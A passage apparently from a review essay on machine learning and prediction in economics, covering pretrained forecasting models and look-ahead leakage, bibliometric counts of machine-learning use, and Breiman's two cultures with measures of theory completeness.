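| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST (pretrained) | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The best model, which the researchers built themselves, reduced the typical error by 2.9% one month ahead and by 0.5% twelve months ahead. These gains were small, but the model beat the benchmark for 86% of the series at one month and for about three quarters at twelve. The Bayesian vector autoregression beat the benchmark for only 17% of the series at twelve months.

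The gains were much larger for some series. For the number of people on US payrolls, MACROCAST's error was 25% smaller than the benchmark's at one month ahead and 10% smaller at a year. The gains came mostly around recessions and financial stress, much as Goulet Coulombe and colleagues had found for nonlinear methods. For the Federal Reserve's interest rate, MACROCAST did far better than the benchmark during the cuts of 2008–09 but worse during the steady increases of 2022–23. The comparison excludes forecasts for January to June 2020 because the pandemic would have dominated the results.

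Combining old and new methods looks promising. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) cites a comparison on US data where the most accurate forecasts came from a hybrid in which a Bayesian vector autoregression made the main forecast and a pretrained model forecast its errors. Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025), in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, used a theoretical model of the economy to simulate millions of datasets and trained a neural network on a mixture of simulated and real data. The network's forecasts were at least as good as those of an ordinary vector autoregression.

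Related series can also help. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests its developers' own model on forecasting the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. The model did about as well as standard statistical methods when given one component at a time, and significantly better when given related components together.

### Models that have already seen the outcome

A rolling evaluation assumes that the model contains no information from after the forecast date. A pretrained model can violate this assumption even when the economist supplies only old data, because its training data may include the outcomes. Economists call this leakage or look-ahead bias. For example, if a model trained in 2025 is used to forecast inflation for 2021, the evaluation partly measures how well the model recalls the 2021 data.

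Even slight leakage can distort comparisons as close as those in the table. An error ratio of 0.971 corresponds to a mean squared error about 6% lower than the benchmark's. A model otherwise no better than the benchmark would match that if it reproduced 6% of the outcomes exactly from its training data, assuming these were as hard to forecast as the rest.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that large language models recall some recent US statistics precisely but are less accurate about earlier decades. The models also mix first releases with later revisions. Telling a model to use only what was known on a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because for any given date it is likely to treat some unreleased figures as already available.

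*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. In simulated tests on past data, their accuracy was comparable to that of existing benchmarks, but the real-time forecasts, made before the outcome was known, were largely inaccurate and out of date.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* reports a better live result for an easier task. Over six months, four language models with web search estimated sixteen US indicators every hour until the official release. The best, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to indicators that move share prices. These were nowcasts, made after the month in question had ended or nearly ended, so they are weak evidence of how well the models would forecast a year ahead. When the researchers let the models continue after a release, the models' estimates jumped to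 the official figure, so a test has to stop before publication.

Waiting for new outcomes removes leakage but leaves few observations, especially for annual forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) compares the alternatives. Removing names and dates from a text takes away some clues, but a model may still recognise the event. Training a new language model for each date works but is expensive.

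Carriero and colleagues found a solution for numerical series that needs less computation. They first trained MACROCAST on about ten million artificial series, which contain no economic history for it to memorize. For each forecast date, they then trained it further on data simulated or resampled from the figures published by that date. Each round of further training takes nine minutes because the model has only a million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2. Chronos-2 had no such protection against leakage, and its developers may have trained it on some of the outcomes in the test. If leakage only helped, its small advantage over the benchmark is an upper limit on what it would have achieved without leakage.

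Stevanović tried to cancel the leakage instead, by having two language models forecast inflation for 2021 in two roles: an economist who had worked through the 1970s and one whose career began in the mid-2000s. The models gave higher forecasts in the older economist's role early in the year, and the gap narrowed as data arrived. If knowledge of the true outcome affects both roles' forecasts equally, it doesn't change the gap between them. But a prompt about the 1970s might also make a model more likely to draw on its training data about 2021, and then the leakage would not cancel.

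### A revised GDP figure and a loan due next month

The statistics office may revise last year's GDP figure next year, so whether an estimate of last year's GDP is a forecast depends on the target. An economist who estimates the value of the goods and services produced last year is predicting a quantity that is already fixed but unmeasured. An economist who estimates the figure the office will publish next September is making a forecast, because that figure also depends on which tax records arrive by then and on whether the office changes its methods. A bond trader might care about the published figure, while an economic historian might care about the output.

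Predicting whether a borrower will make a loan payment due next month is a forecast, because the borrower has not yet paid or failed to pay and could still lose a job next week. Banks usually treat default as an ordinary prediction problem, with thousands of past borrowers, a list of features and a random hold-out sample. That description fits better when the bank is guessing whether the borrower missed a payment yesterday that its computer has not yet recorded, which is a prediction of the present.

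The bank has many more outcomes to learn from than someone forecasting GDP, but those outcomes are not independent. Suppose it has 10,000 loans, each with a 2% chance of default. The bank would expect 200 defaults, and if they were independent, the standard deviation would be 14. A recession that doubles everyone's risk would bring about 400. Testing the rule on a random hold-out sample of last year's loans would not reveal this risk, because the borrowers in both samples lived through the same months. The bank should fit its rule to loans due up to some date and test it on loans due later, preferably over a period that includes a recession.

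## How many economists use machine learning

Nobody knows how many economists make predictions at work, partly because employers don't have to publish what they do. A bank, for example, can run a model of loan defaults for years without publishing anything about it. Researchers have instead measured the share of economics papers that contain phrases such as "machine learning", because papers are easy to collect and search. By this measure, machine learning was rare in economics in the late 2010s and had become more common by 2022, but methods of causal estimation were still far more common. The exact figures depend heavily on which papers and phrases the researchers chose.

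### One working paper in forty

The most useful count for economics comes from Currie, Kleven and Zwiers (2020), in *Technology and Big Data Are Changing Economics*. Their sample contains 10,324 working papers in applied microeconomics, which covers subjects such as work, health, education and taxes. These papers date from January 1980 to June 2018 and come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation through which many prominent economists circulate their work before a journal publishes it. The sample also includes about 2,800 applied microeconomics articles from the five most prestigious general journals, published between 2004 and August 2019. They used a program to search the full text of every paper, except the reference list, for phrases associated with each method.

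Currie and colleagues counted a paper as mentioning machine learning if it contained "machine learning", "lasso" or "random forest" at least once. They found that 2.5% of recent NBER papers did. Over 40% of the NBER papers mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method, as did about 35% of the journal articles. A quasi-experimental method uses a situation that works like a lottery, although nobody designed it as one. Almost 25% of the NBER papers mentioned the most popular of these methods, difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed for people affected by a policy with how it changed for people who were not.

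Economists have turned towards such designs since the 1990s, a shift they call the credibility revolution. In the same two samples, the share of papers that explicitly discuss identification rose from around 4% to 50%. Economists took up machine learning much later. Currie and colleagues grouped it with other recent additions, such as text analysis and pre-analysis plans (public commitments to a method before seeing the results). It was the most popular of the group.

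Most of their charts plot five-year moving averages, which lag behind anything rising fast. If the share of papers mentioning machine learning had climbed steadily from zero to 5% over five years, its average would be 2.5%. If the published figure is also an average, the share in the final year may have been well above 2.5%.

### Fifteen articles in ten journals

A Bank of Canada review of ten leading economics journals found 4 articles that used machine learning in 2018, 5 in 2019, 7 in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 15 in 2022. Counts this small vary by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 4 to 15.

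The review doesn't give the journals' total output, so the exact shares are unknown. But the ten journals include all five that Currie and colleagues searched, which allows a rough upper limit. Those five published 4,344 papers in a little over fifteen years, or about 280 a year. If those five kept up that pace, 15 articles would be about 5% of their output in 2022. The share for all ten journals must be lower, since the other five publish articles too.

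The figures of 2.5% and nearly 5% are not comparable, so they do not show growth. The Bank of Canada searched for "machine learning", "ensemble learning", "deep learning", "statistical learning", "reinforcement learning" and "natural language processing", but not for "lasso" or "random forest". The journals it searched cover macroeconomics and econometric theory as well as applied microeconomics.

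Leading journals may also be slow to pick up new methods. Currie and colleagues found that references to administrative data, such as tax records, rose in the top five journals about three years later than in NBER papers. A Philadelphia Fed article provides similar evidence from phrases in the titles and abstracts of 281,102 economics papers from 1985 to 2025. Among papers published in journals, those that relied on newer phrases were 50% less likely to have appeared in a top journal, after adjusting for citations.

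The examples in the Bank of Canada review show that papers labelled "machine learning" can have very different purposes. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied a causal question, how transparency affects the way central bankers deliberate, and used an algorithm that sorts text into topics only to help measure the outcome. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer predicted heart attacks to test how well doctors diagnose them, which resembles the bail study. Lilia Maliar, Serguei Maliar and Pablo Winant used machine learning to solve the equations of theoretical models, which involves no predictions about unobserved people or villages.

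### Causal methods kept spreading

Economists have not retreated from causal estimation since 2018, even if their use of machine learning has grown. *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) extended Currie and colleagues' approach to about 31,500 NBER papers from 1982 to 2025 and 12,300 articles from eleven economics and finance journals. By 2024, 63% of applied microeconomics papers mentioned an experimental or quasi-experimental method. The figure was 47% in finance and 39% in macroeconomics and the remaining fields, roughly the level of applied microeconomics in 2008–2010.

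Part of the rise from "over 40%" to 63% may come from a wider definition of quasi-experimental methods. Goldsmith-Pinkham includes instrumental variables, which Currie and colleagues tracked separately. Difference-in-differences accounts for most of the growth outside applied microeconomics. Counting it raises the finance share by roughly 55%, from about 30% to 47%.

Goldsmith-Pinkham also found a wide gap between the methods that econometricians study and the ones that applied economists use. Articles in the *Journal of Econometrics* mostly concern nonparametric estimation, which fits a relationship without assuming its shape in advance, and the behaviour of estimators in very large samples. Applied researchers mostly write about difference-in-differences and identification. The *Journal of Econometrics* is one of the ten journals in the Bank of Canada's count, so an article there that proves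 a theorem about random forests would count as much as one that uses a random forest to answer an economic question.

*Causal Claims in Economics* (Garg and Fetzer, 2026) tracks the credibility revolution by counting claims instead of papers. It covers 44,852 working papers from the NBER and its European counterpart, the Centre for Economic Policy Research. Garg and Fetzer used a language model to extract the claimed relationships between economic variables, and the evidence for each, from the first 30 pages of every paper. They repeated the extraction nine times and kept the claims that appeared in at least four runs. They classed a claim as causal if it rested on an experiment or a standard quasi-experimental design.

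The average share of causal claims in a paper rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 21.5% in 2010 and 31.7% in 2020, then rose slightly to 32.6% in 2023. The share varies a great deal between fields.

| Field | Causal share of claims before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.7% | 41.9% |
| Urban | 9.0% | 37.4% |
| Development | 6.9% | 37.2% |
| Finance | 6.6% | 22.1% |
| Econometrics | 15.3% | 21.2% |
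| Macroeconomics | 6.3% | 12.9% |

The remaining two thirds of claims include theoretical arguments, descriptions and correlations, as well as any forecasts. Garg and Fetzer chart the spread of nine methods, including difference-in-differences and simulation, but not machine learning.

Their early figures may also be unreliable. The language model found difference-in-differences in 10.5% of papers from 1980, whereas Currie and colleagues found almost no references to it until 1990. Some of this gap could be real, because economists used the method before they had a name for it. Currie and colleagues trace it to a 1978 paper by Orley Ashenfelter, which a word search would miss. But one paper in ten seems far too many for 1980, and the model may have mislabeled simpler comparisons as difference-in-differences.

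Machine learning may still be early in its spread. The Philadelphia Fed article finds that 50 phrases about data and empirical methods took an average of 10.4 years to go from half of their peak popularity to the peak, compared with 4.6 years for phrases about policy topics. Machine learning reached one paper in forty around 2018, so it could easily be years away from its peak.

Economists' use of machine learning could also fade. Use of synthetic control, which compares one region with a weighted mix of others, was growing rapidly when Currie and colleagues did their count, but Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024) found that mentions of it had fallen since 2020.

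### Economics among the sciences

Researchers who study science as a whole report much higher numbers. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, searched about 77 million English abstracts from 20 fields for terms related to artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly 9% of those from 2022 contained at least one, up roughly thirteenfold since 1985. This figure covers all 20 fields, including computer science, so it is weak evidence about economics. Duede and colleagues also aimed to include every paper that engages with AI in any way, even a philosopher's essay on the ethics of AI. They acknowledge that they can't separate papers that use AI from papers that develop or discuss it.

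They report one result specific to economics. They converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists, and compared the averages for different groups of papers. Since 1985, economics papers that engage with AI have become 19.1% more similar to AI papers in computer science, while other economics papers have become only 1.1% more similar to them. Within economics, the similarity between papers that engage with AI and those that don't fell by 3.9%. Economics papers that engage with AI have apparently moved towards computer science without the rest of the field doing the same.

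*From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) gives more direct evidence of which methods economists use. It covers 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 whose title or abstract mentions at least one of 255 techniques. It classes linear regression and logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes) as tools for inference, which researchers use to understand relationships, and neural networks and boosting as tools for prediction. Between 1990–2015 and 2016–2025, regression became much less prominent in most fields, including medicine and engineering, but held steady or grew slightly in economics, business and the humanities.

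This is consistent with economics having stayed with regression while other disciplines moved to deep learning. However, in the same study, regression declined across the social sciences, a group that also includes psychology. Economics may differ from the other social sciences, but the two results also use different comparisons. The result for economics compares two long periods, while the result for the social sciences tracks changes from year to year. If regression's share averaged 2% up to 2015, jumped to 5% in 2016 and then fell steadily to 3% by 2025, its average would rise from 2% in the first period to 4% in the second, even though the share fell throughout the years after 2016.

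The yearly figures also split each paper's weight among the techniques it mentions. A paper whose abstract mentions only logistic regression counts as one paper for regression. If the abstract also mentions a neural network, it counts as half a paper for each. Regression's share can therefore fall even if just as many papers use it.

Neither result is strong evidence about the methods economists use, because economists take regression for granted and rarely mention it in their abstracts. Readers also can't tell from a technique's name what it was used for. For example, an employment office that uses logistic regression to score jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment is making predictions, though Méndez Isla and colleagues class logistic regression as a tool for inference.

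### What a word search misses

Suppose a share $u$ of papers really use machine learning. A search finds a fraction $s$ of them, and it also flags a fraction $f$ of the other papers, perhaps because they mention machine learning as an idea for future research. The measured share is

$$m = s\,u + f\,(1-u).$$

Nobody has published $s$ and $f$ for Currie and colleagues' search, so the table uses assumed values. It shows the true share implied by the measured share if the search finds 70% of the papers that use a method.

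| Papers that mention the method without using it | True share if the search finds 2.5% | True share if the search finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 57% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 57% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 56% |

Passing mentions can account for most of the apparent use of a rare method, though they hardly matter for a common one. Currie and colleagues designed their search by trial and error to limit both kinds of mistake. They argue that the remaining errors are not a major concern because they care mainly about trends. That is reasonable, but anyone who quotes the 2.5% as a measure of how many economists use machine learning is relying on the level, which those errors can distort.

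A language model can do better than a word search at separating papers that use AI as a research method from papers that only mention it. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, used one to try this in a study of 227 million scholarly works published since 1960. The model copied out the sentences in each abstract that describe the study's methods, then listed those methods and labelled each one as AI or not. The researchers compared the results with human judgements of 911 abstracts. Even on this stricter definition, AI use grew exponentially after 2015, but it was concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science.

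The category of AI is vague. In the same project, Castro-Torres and colleagues asked four researchers from sociology, archaeology, law and media studies to classify a list of terms, which grew to 115 as they suggested additions. All four agreed that only 60 of the terms were related to AI. A bibliometric study of economics, *Artificial intelligence in the field of economics* (2022), includes expert systems, which typically apply rules written by people and need not learn from data, so an economist can publish a paper on AI in that sense without using machine learning.

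Castro-Torres and colleagues also object to measuring machine learning use as a share of all papers, because a purely theoretical paper has no data to apply it to. In Garg and Fetzer's sample, theoretical and other non-empirical work fell from 51% of papers in 1980 to 28% in 2023. If 3% of all papers had used machine learning in both years, and all of those had been empirical, the share of empirical papers using it would have fallen from 6.1% to 4.2%.

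Even an accurate count of papers that use machine learning would include some causal estimation and leave out much of the predictive work that economists do. For example, Angrist and Frandsen's study of private colleges used lassos to estimate a causal effect, and "lasso" is one of the phrases that Currie and colleagues searched for. An economist who forecasts inflation with an autoregression is predicting, but may never use any of those phrases.

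Macroeconomic forecasting is also poorly represented in these samples. The NBER assigns its papers to research programmes, and Currie and colleagues dropped any paper assigned to a programme outside applied microeconomics, even if it was also assigned to one within it. For example, they excluded papers listed under both public economics and economic fluctuations. They kept 10,324 of the roughly 25,000 NBER papers they had collected.

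The ten journals the Bank of Canada covered include two that specialise in macroeconomics, but not the two that published some of the best-known tests of machine learning in that field. Medeiros and his co-authors published their study of US inflation in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, and Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors published their test in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics*. The early studies that predicted poverty from satellite images and phone records appeared in *Science*, so a search of economics journals would miss them too.

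### AI assistants in economics papers

Since 2023, economists have also used AI as an assistant to write code, clean data or edit text. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, looked for statements that authors had used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or code) in a sample drawn from 56,585 records of working papers. The records came from 24 series, including those of university departments, central banks and research networks. The share of papers with such a statement rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five in July–October 2026.

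The disclosure statements cover only generative AI, so this doesn't mean that a fifth of economics papers now use predictive methods. About four in five of the statements that give enough detail mention work such as coding, data preparation, searching or analysis, and most of the rest mention only writing. An economist might disclose using an AI assistant to code a difference-in-differences regression, which estimates a causal effect, but would have nothing to disclose after fitting a random forest without a chatbot's help, because a random forest isn't generative AI.

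The two kinds of use can overlap. For example, a language model that labels congressional bills by topic is both an assistant and a tool for prediction. Fourie's paper also includes both kinds of use. Claude, Gemini and GPT-6 helped with its drafting, editing and code, and it uses a detector trained on older economics articles and text from language models to predict whether prose is machine-written. Its main results come from regressions that compare papers by the same economist.

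Disclosure is voluntary, so the true use of AI assistants is probably higher than one in five. Only about one in eight of the papers flagged by the detector disclosed using AI. Some of the others may have been flagged wrongly, since the detector measures only how closely the prose resembles a language model's. It also misses many papers that used AI, flagging only about one in seven of those that disclosed it, because help with code doesn't show in an introduction.

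### Central banks and technology firms

Central banks have to forecast inflation and output, so their economists probably predict more than academics do. In *Big Data and Machine Learning in Central Banking* (2021), Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and José María Serena reported on a survey of members of the Irving Fisher Committee, a network of central banks concerned with statistics. Most of the banks were formally discussing big data. They reported using it with machine learning in research, monetary policy, financial stability and the supervision of commercial banks.

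A survey of institutions can make a method look far more common than a count of papers or people would. Suppose fifty central banks each employ 200 economists, and two economists at each bank use machine learning. Every bank can truthfully say it uses machine learning, although 99% of its economists don't. "Big data" is also broader than machine learning, since a bank can analyse millions of loan records with an ordinary regression.

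The Bank of Canada review describes models that nowcast the economy during a crisis, and neural networks that look for anomalies in the systems banks use to make large payments to each other. A model that flags unusual payments could be used every day without appearing in any count of publications.

Technology firms are harder still to measure, because they publish much less about their work. Susan Athey and Michael Luca described the growing number of economists at these firms in *Economists (and Economics) in Tech Companies* (2019), and reported that Amazon had hired more than 150 with doctorates in the preceding few years. That figure doesn't show how many of them make predictions. A retailer may well hire computer scientists to forecast demand, so that it can decide how much stock to order, and economists to estimate how a price change would affect sales.

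## Why economists adopted prediction slowly, and whether they should use it more

Statisticians hesitated over machine learning before economists did. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, accused other statisticians of ignoring it and divided the field into two cultures. Members of the first assume a model of how nature produces the data, such as a linear regression with random noise, and estimate its parameters. Members of the second treat nature as a black box and look for any algorithm that predicts its output accurately. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second. In a published reply, Brad Efron said the second was much larger than that, at least around Stanford.

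Breiman had formed his views as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, without paying a trained chemist to study each one. He built a decision tree from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a compound's mass spectrum, a cheap laboratory measurement. The tree was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. Accuracy was all that mattered, because the agency didn't need to know the effect of changing anything.

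By 2019, Athey and Imbens thought Breiman's description no longer applied to statistics, where many textbooks now teach both kinds of method. They repeated his advice for economists, who had moved more slowly. There are several explanations for the delay, supported mostly by the testimony of leading economists.

### Mostly causal questions

The most obvious explanation is that economists often want to know causes, which prediction alone does not reveal. A labour economist who wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment has little use for a rule that only predicts employment, however accurate. The history of the field fits this explanation. *Machine Learning and Model Selection*, by Reguly, Maasoumi and Mátyás, describes how machine-learning researchers turned prediction into a well-defined problem of minimising a loss, while most econometricians kept their emphasis on identification,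 interpretation and inference. Joshua Angrist's objections in Nobel Conversations fit it too. He objected that machine learning lacked insight into causes, though he agreed that it was a better tool for fitting curves and said that weak theory was not his complaint.

But some important decisions, such as who should get a new hip, do depend on a prediction, and Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that economists had neglected those as well. Economists also choose questions partly by what they can publish. If journals prefer causal estimates, young economists will look for causal questions, which would partly explain the shortage of predictive ones.

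### Small samples and simple relationships

A flexible method needs plenty of data and a complicated pattern to find. Imbens argued in Nobel Conversations that the patterns economists study are often simpler. Economists already know a lot about how their variables are related, and in many cases raising one variable moves the other in only one direction. More education, for example, raises earnings for nearly everybody. Machine learning does best on tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where a darker pixel can make a given digit more or less likely depending on the pixels around it.

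Some comparisons support this. In the experiment with American house values, a random forest was only a little more accurate than ordinary regression. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared a random forest with prospect theory for predicting how people value gambles. Prospect theory, a model with four parameters that lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, had errors only 6% larger on average.

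Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists laboratory problems in which economic models predict roughly as well as machine learning algorithms, such as choices between gambles with two or three known outcomes. The models do much worse in other problems, such as valuing gambles with unknown probabilities or predicting how people play a game they have never seen before. Liang considers it an open question what distinguishes the two groups of problems.

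Small samples probably explain the slow adoption of prediction less well than they used to, since many economists now work with tax and benefit records. Currie and her co-authors found that references to these records and to quasi-experimental methods both rose, which suggests that many economists with large samples used them to estimate effects.

### What referees reward

Athey and Imbens think culture, in Breiman's sense, may account for a large part of the delay. Economics journals expect a new method to come with proofs that, in large samples, its estimates settle on the true value, their errors follow a normal distribution, and no comparable method is more precise. Machine-learning researchers more often show that an algorithm predicts well on particular datasets. According to Athey and Imbens, econometricians rarely name predictive accuracy as a goal or even measure it. Introductory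 textbooks tend to take the form of a regression as given, perhaps by economic theory, and teach students to estimate it efficiently, but teach little about checking it on new data.

Imbens was blunter in Nobel Conversations. He said that Breiman would have had "a very hard time" publishing his work on regression trees in econometrics journals. For years econometricians had used kernel regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted average of nearby cases. Imbens said it was great for proving theorems but not very useful, and that the machine-learning methods were far better. His remark about Breiman is a guess about what referees would have done, but he was unusually well placed to make it as the editor of *Econometrica*, a leading journal.

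He also recalled that other econometricians objected to his early work with Angrist on the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people whose treatment an instrument changes. They said the two had started with an estimator and then worked out what it estimated, when they should have first decided what to estimate. The local average treatment effect is now a standard concept, so economists' conventions can change.

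The machine-learning methods that economists did adopt fit this explanation, since post-double-selection, double machine learning and causal forests all arrived with theorems and confidence intervals. But they fit the first explanation equally well, because they all estimate causal effects. In statistics, Breiman complained that every article in the main theoretical journal began by assuming a model and went on to large-sample mathematics. Statisticians still accepted machine learning sooner than economists did, so a taste for theorems can't fully explain why economists were slow.

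Referees also have a reason to ask for standard errors. In the same conversation, Isaiah Andrews wondered how much he should change his mind in response to an algorithm's output if it came with no measure of uncertainty. Imbens replied that research could proceed in stages, with one person publishing an algorithm that works well by some criterion and another perhaps working out later how to attach a confidence interval to it. Athey and Imbens think that estimates of treatment effects often need confidence intervals, but that a pure prediction problem may not.

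### Rules that nobody can read

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a tree to a group of Colorado judges to explain why criminal cases took so long. One branch separated a district with longer delays, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because a forest combines the votes of a hundred or so trees and can't be read the way the judges read that one.

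Economists want readable models so that they can check them against other evidence as well as discuss them. In the simplest model of how people value gambles, a single parameter measures how much they dislike risk. An economist can compare its value with estimates from insurance or share-trading, and can reject it if it is absurd. The individual splits in a random forest have no such meaning, so economists can't check them this way.

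Breiman advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the rule works. His own findings show that the second step can be hard. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and many of these regressions typically fit within 1% of the best one but differ in which variables they make look important. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently. The ten lassos fitted to house values showed the same effect.

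But the Rashomon effect also weakens the case for readable models. An economist who publishes one readable regression has often picked it from many that fit about as well. Reading its coefficients is useful only if there is some reason to trust that regression over the others, for example because a lottery decided who got the treatment.

### Should a theory that explains also predict?

If economists adopted prediction slowly partly out of habit, they may be missing something useful. One argument for using it more is that anyone who understands how an outcome comes about should be able to predict it. Breiman proposed testing a model by giving it the same inputs as nature and comparing the outputs. He warned that without this check, a researcher's conclusions are about the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

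Breiman described a university study that regressed professors' pay on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted it as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear model described the data. The usual tests of fit might not have shown whether it did. In a simulation with seven variables, he found that they rejected a linear model only when the true relationship was extremely curved.

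A better prediction of professors' pay would not have settled the question of discrimination either. A forest might predict every salary almost perfectly and leave open whether the university would have paid a woman more had she been a man. Accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether a causal claim is true. Suppose a lottery gives half of all jobseekers a place on a course that raises monthly earnings by 100 euros, and earnings otherwise have a standard deviation of 1,000 euros. Knowing who took the course accounts for

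$$\frac{0.25\times100^2}{1{,}000^2+0.25\times100^2}\approx0.25\%$$

of the variation in earnings. As a prediction this is nearly worthless. But with 10,000 people the effect is five times its standard error, and the course may well be worth its cost. In the example of schooling and ability, by contrast, a slope that was twice the causal effect predicted very well.

The statistician David Cox suggested a better version of the demand when he wrote, in a reply printed with Breiman's article, that the best test of a theory is its ability to predict in new contexts. A theory of why the course works should predict what happens when another region introduces it, even if it does little to predict which of two jobseekers will earn more.

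### Trying twenty specifications

Another argument concerns honesty, because an economist can run a regression with many different sets of controls and publish the version that looks best. If a treatment has no effect and the economist tries 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real versions overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

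A hold-out sample guards against this. The economist searches in one half of the data and tests only the chosen version in the other half, where the chance of a false positive is again 5%. Liang compares out-of-sample testing to testing a theory on a new dataset, and considers it essential for flexible algorithms but not strictly necessary for a model with only a few parameters, which can't memorise much. That exception applies only to a model the researcher fixed in advance, because picking one small regression out of hundreds is itself a flexible procedure.

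Testing on a held-out half of the sample makes standard errors about 41% larger than testing on all of it. If a true effect is three standard errors from zero in the full sample, a test has an 85% chance of detecting it there and a 56% chance in half of the sample. That is a serious loss for an economist whose data cover 50 states or 600 households. A hold-out sample also protects against chance findings but not against confounding. And it works only once, because an economist who fails the test and resumes searching is then using the hold-out sample as more data for fitting.

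### How much a theory leaves unexplained

The most original argument for prediction is that it can show how much a theory could be improved. A model's error alone doesn't show this, because some of the error is noise that no model could remove. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting the direction of share prices but very poor in predicting the movement of the planets.

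Their measure, called completeness, compares a model with a naive rule at one end and the best possible rule at the other:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}},$$

where each $E$ is an expected prediction error. A model that does no better than the naive rule scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable from the given features scores 1.

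Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table to estimate the error of the best possible rule. In one application, 179 students in Zurich reported the smallest sure payment they would take in place of each of the same 50 gambles, which gave about 178 answers per gamble. For each gamble, the table predicts the average answer in the fitting data. With so many answers, no rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities can do much better. The naive rule predicts that people value a gamble at its average payout. Expected utility theory allows for dislike of risk but assumes that people weight the prizes by their true probabilities.

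| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory reduces the naive rule's error by 36.43 out of a possible 38.23, although almost two thirds of the error remains. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from people giving different answers to the same gamble. An economist who wants better predictions should therefore find out more about the people instead of adjusting the formula. When the researchers sorted students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, the table's error fell to 55.45, although this test used a different selection of students and gambles.

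A model's completeness score depends on the dataset. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games, in which some players think further ahead than others. It was 68% complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97% complete for games in which one action did much better than the rest against an opponent choosing at random. An economist who used only the second set of games would have concluded that the theory was almost complete.

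A lookup table also needs many observations with identical features. Laboratory experiments provide them, but in a housing survey with 150 variables, hardly any two houses match on all of them. Liang explains that researchers can use a random forest as the benchmark instead. If another rule predicts better than the forest, the economic model will look more complete than it is.

Finally, a model may score high on completeness only because it can fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits made-up data. A restrictiveness of 0 means the model can reproduce any pattern, and 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. For gambles with two prizes, prospect theory scores only 0.28, according to Liang, so its 95% completeness is weak evidence that it describes how people think. It rules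 out more behaviour when gambles have more prizes, so a good fit there would be more convincing. Researchers draw the made-up data from a set of patterns they define beforehand, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes, so the restrictiveness score depends partly on that choice.

The original version of completeness scores a theory only at its best-fitting parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) introduces a version that accounts for flexibility by scoring the theory over a distribution of values, so a theory scores lower if many of the values it allows would fit badly.

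### Finding what the theory missed

When an algorithm predicts better than a theory, economists can use it to find what the theory leaves out. Liang describes how she and Drew Fudenberg did this for a simple theory of games, in which players choose the action that pays most on average against an opponent who picks at random. An algorithm predicted better, so they looked at the games where it was right and the theory was wrong, and saw that players were avoiding risky actions. When they added a dislike of risk to the theory, it became as accurate as the algorithm, and it also predicted well in new games.

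They also trained an algorithm to recognize games that the original theory predicted badly, and used it to pick new games where the theory was likely to fail. The theory did fail when people played these games, and a different model better explained the pattern in their play. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan built a similar procedure that searches for choices that violate expected utility theory. It rediscovered the Allais paradox, a famous violation involving choices between gambles, and found others that nobody had documented.

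In each case a person still had to look at the examples and put the pattern into words. Liang thinks that language models may eventually help with this step, although their training data may limit the explanations they produce. Most of the examples are also laboratory games and gambles, in which researchers can collect as many new observations as they can pay for. Macroeconomists can't generate new recessions to find out where a theory fails.

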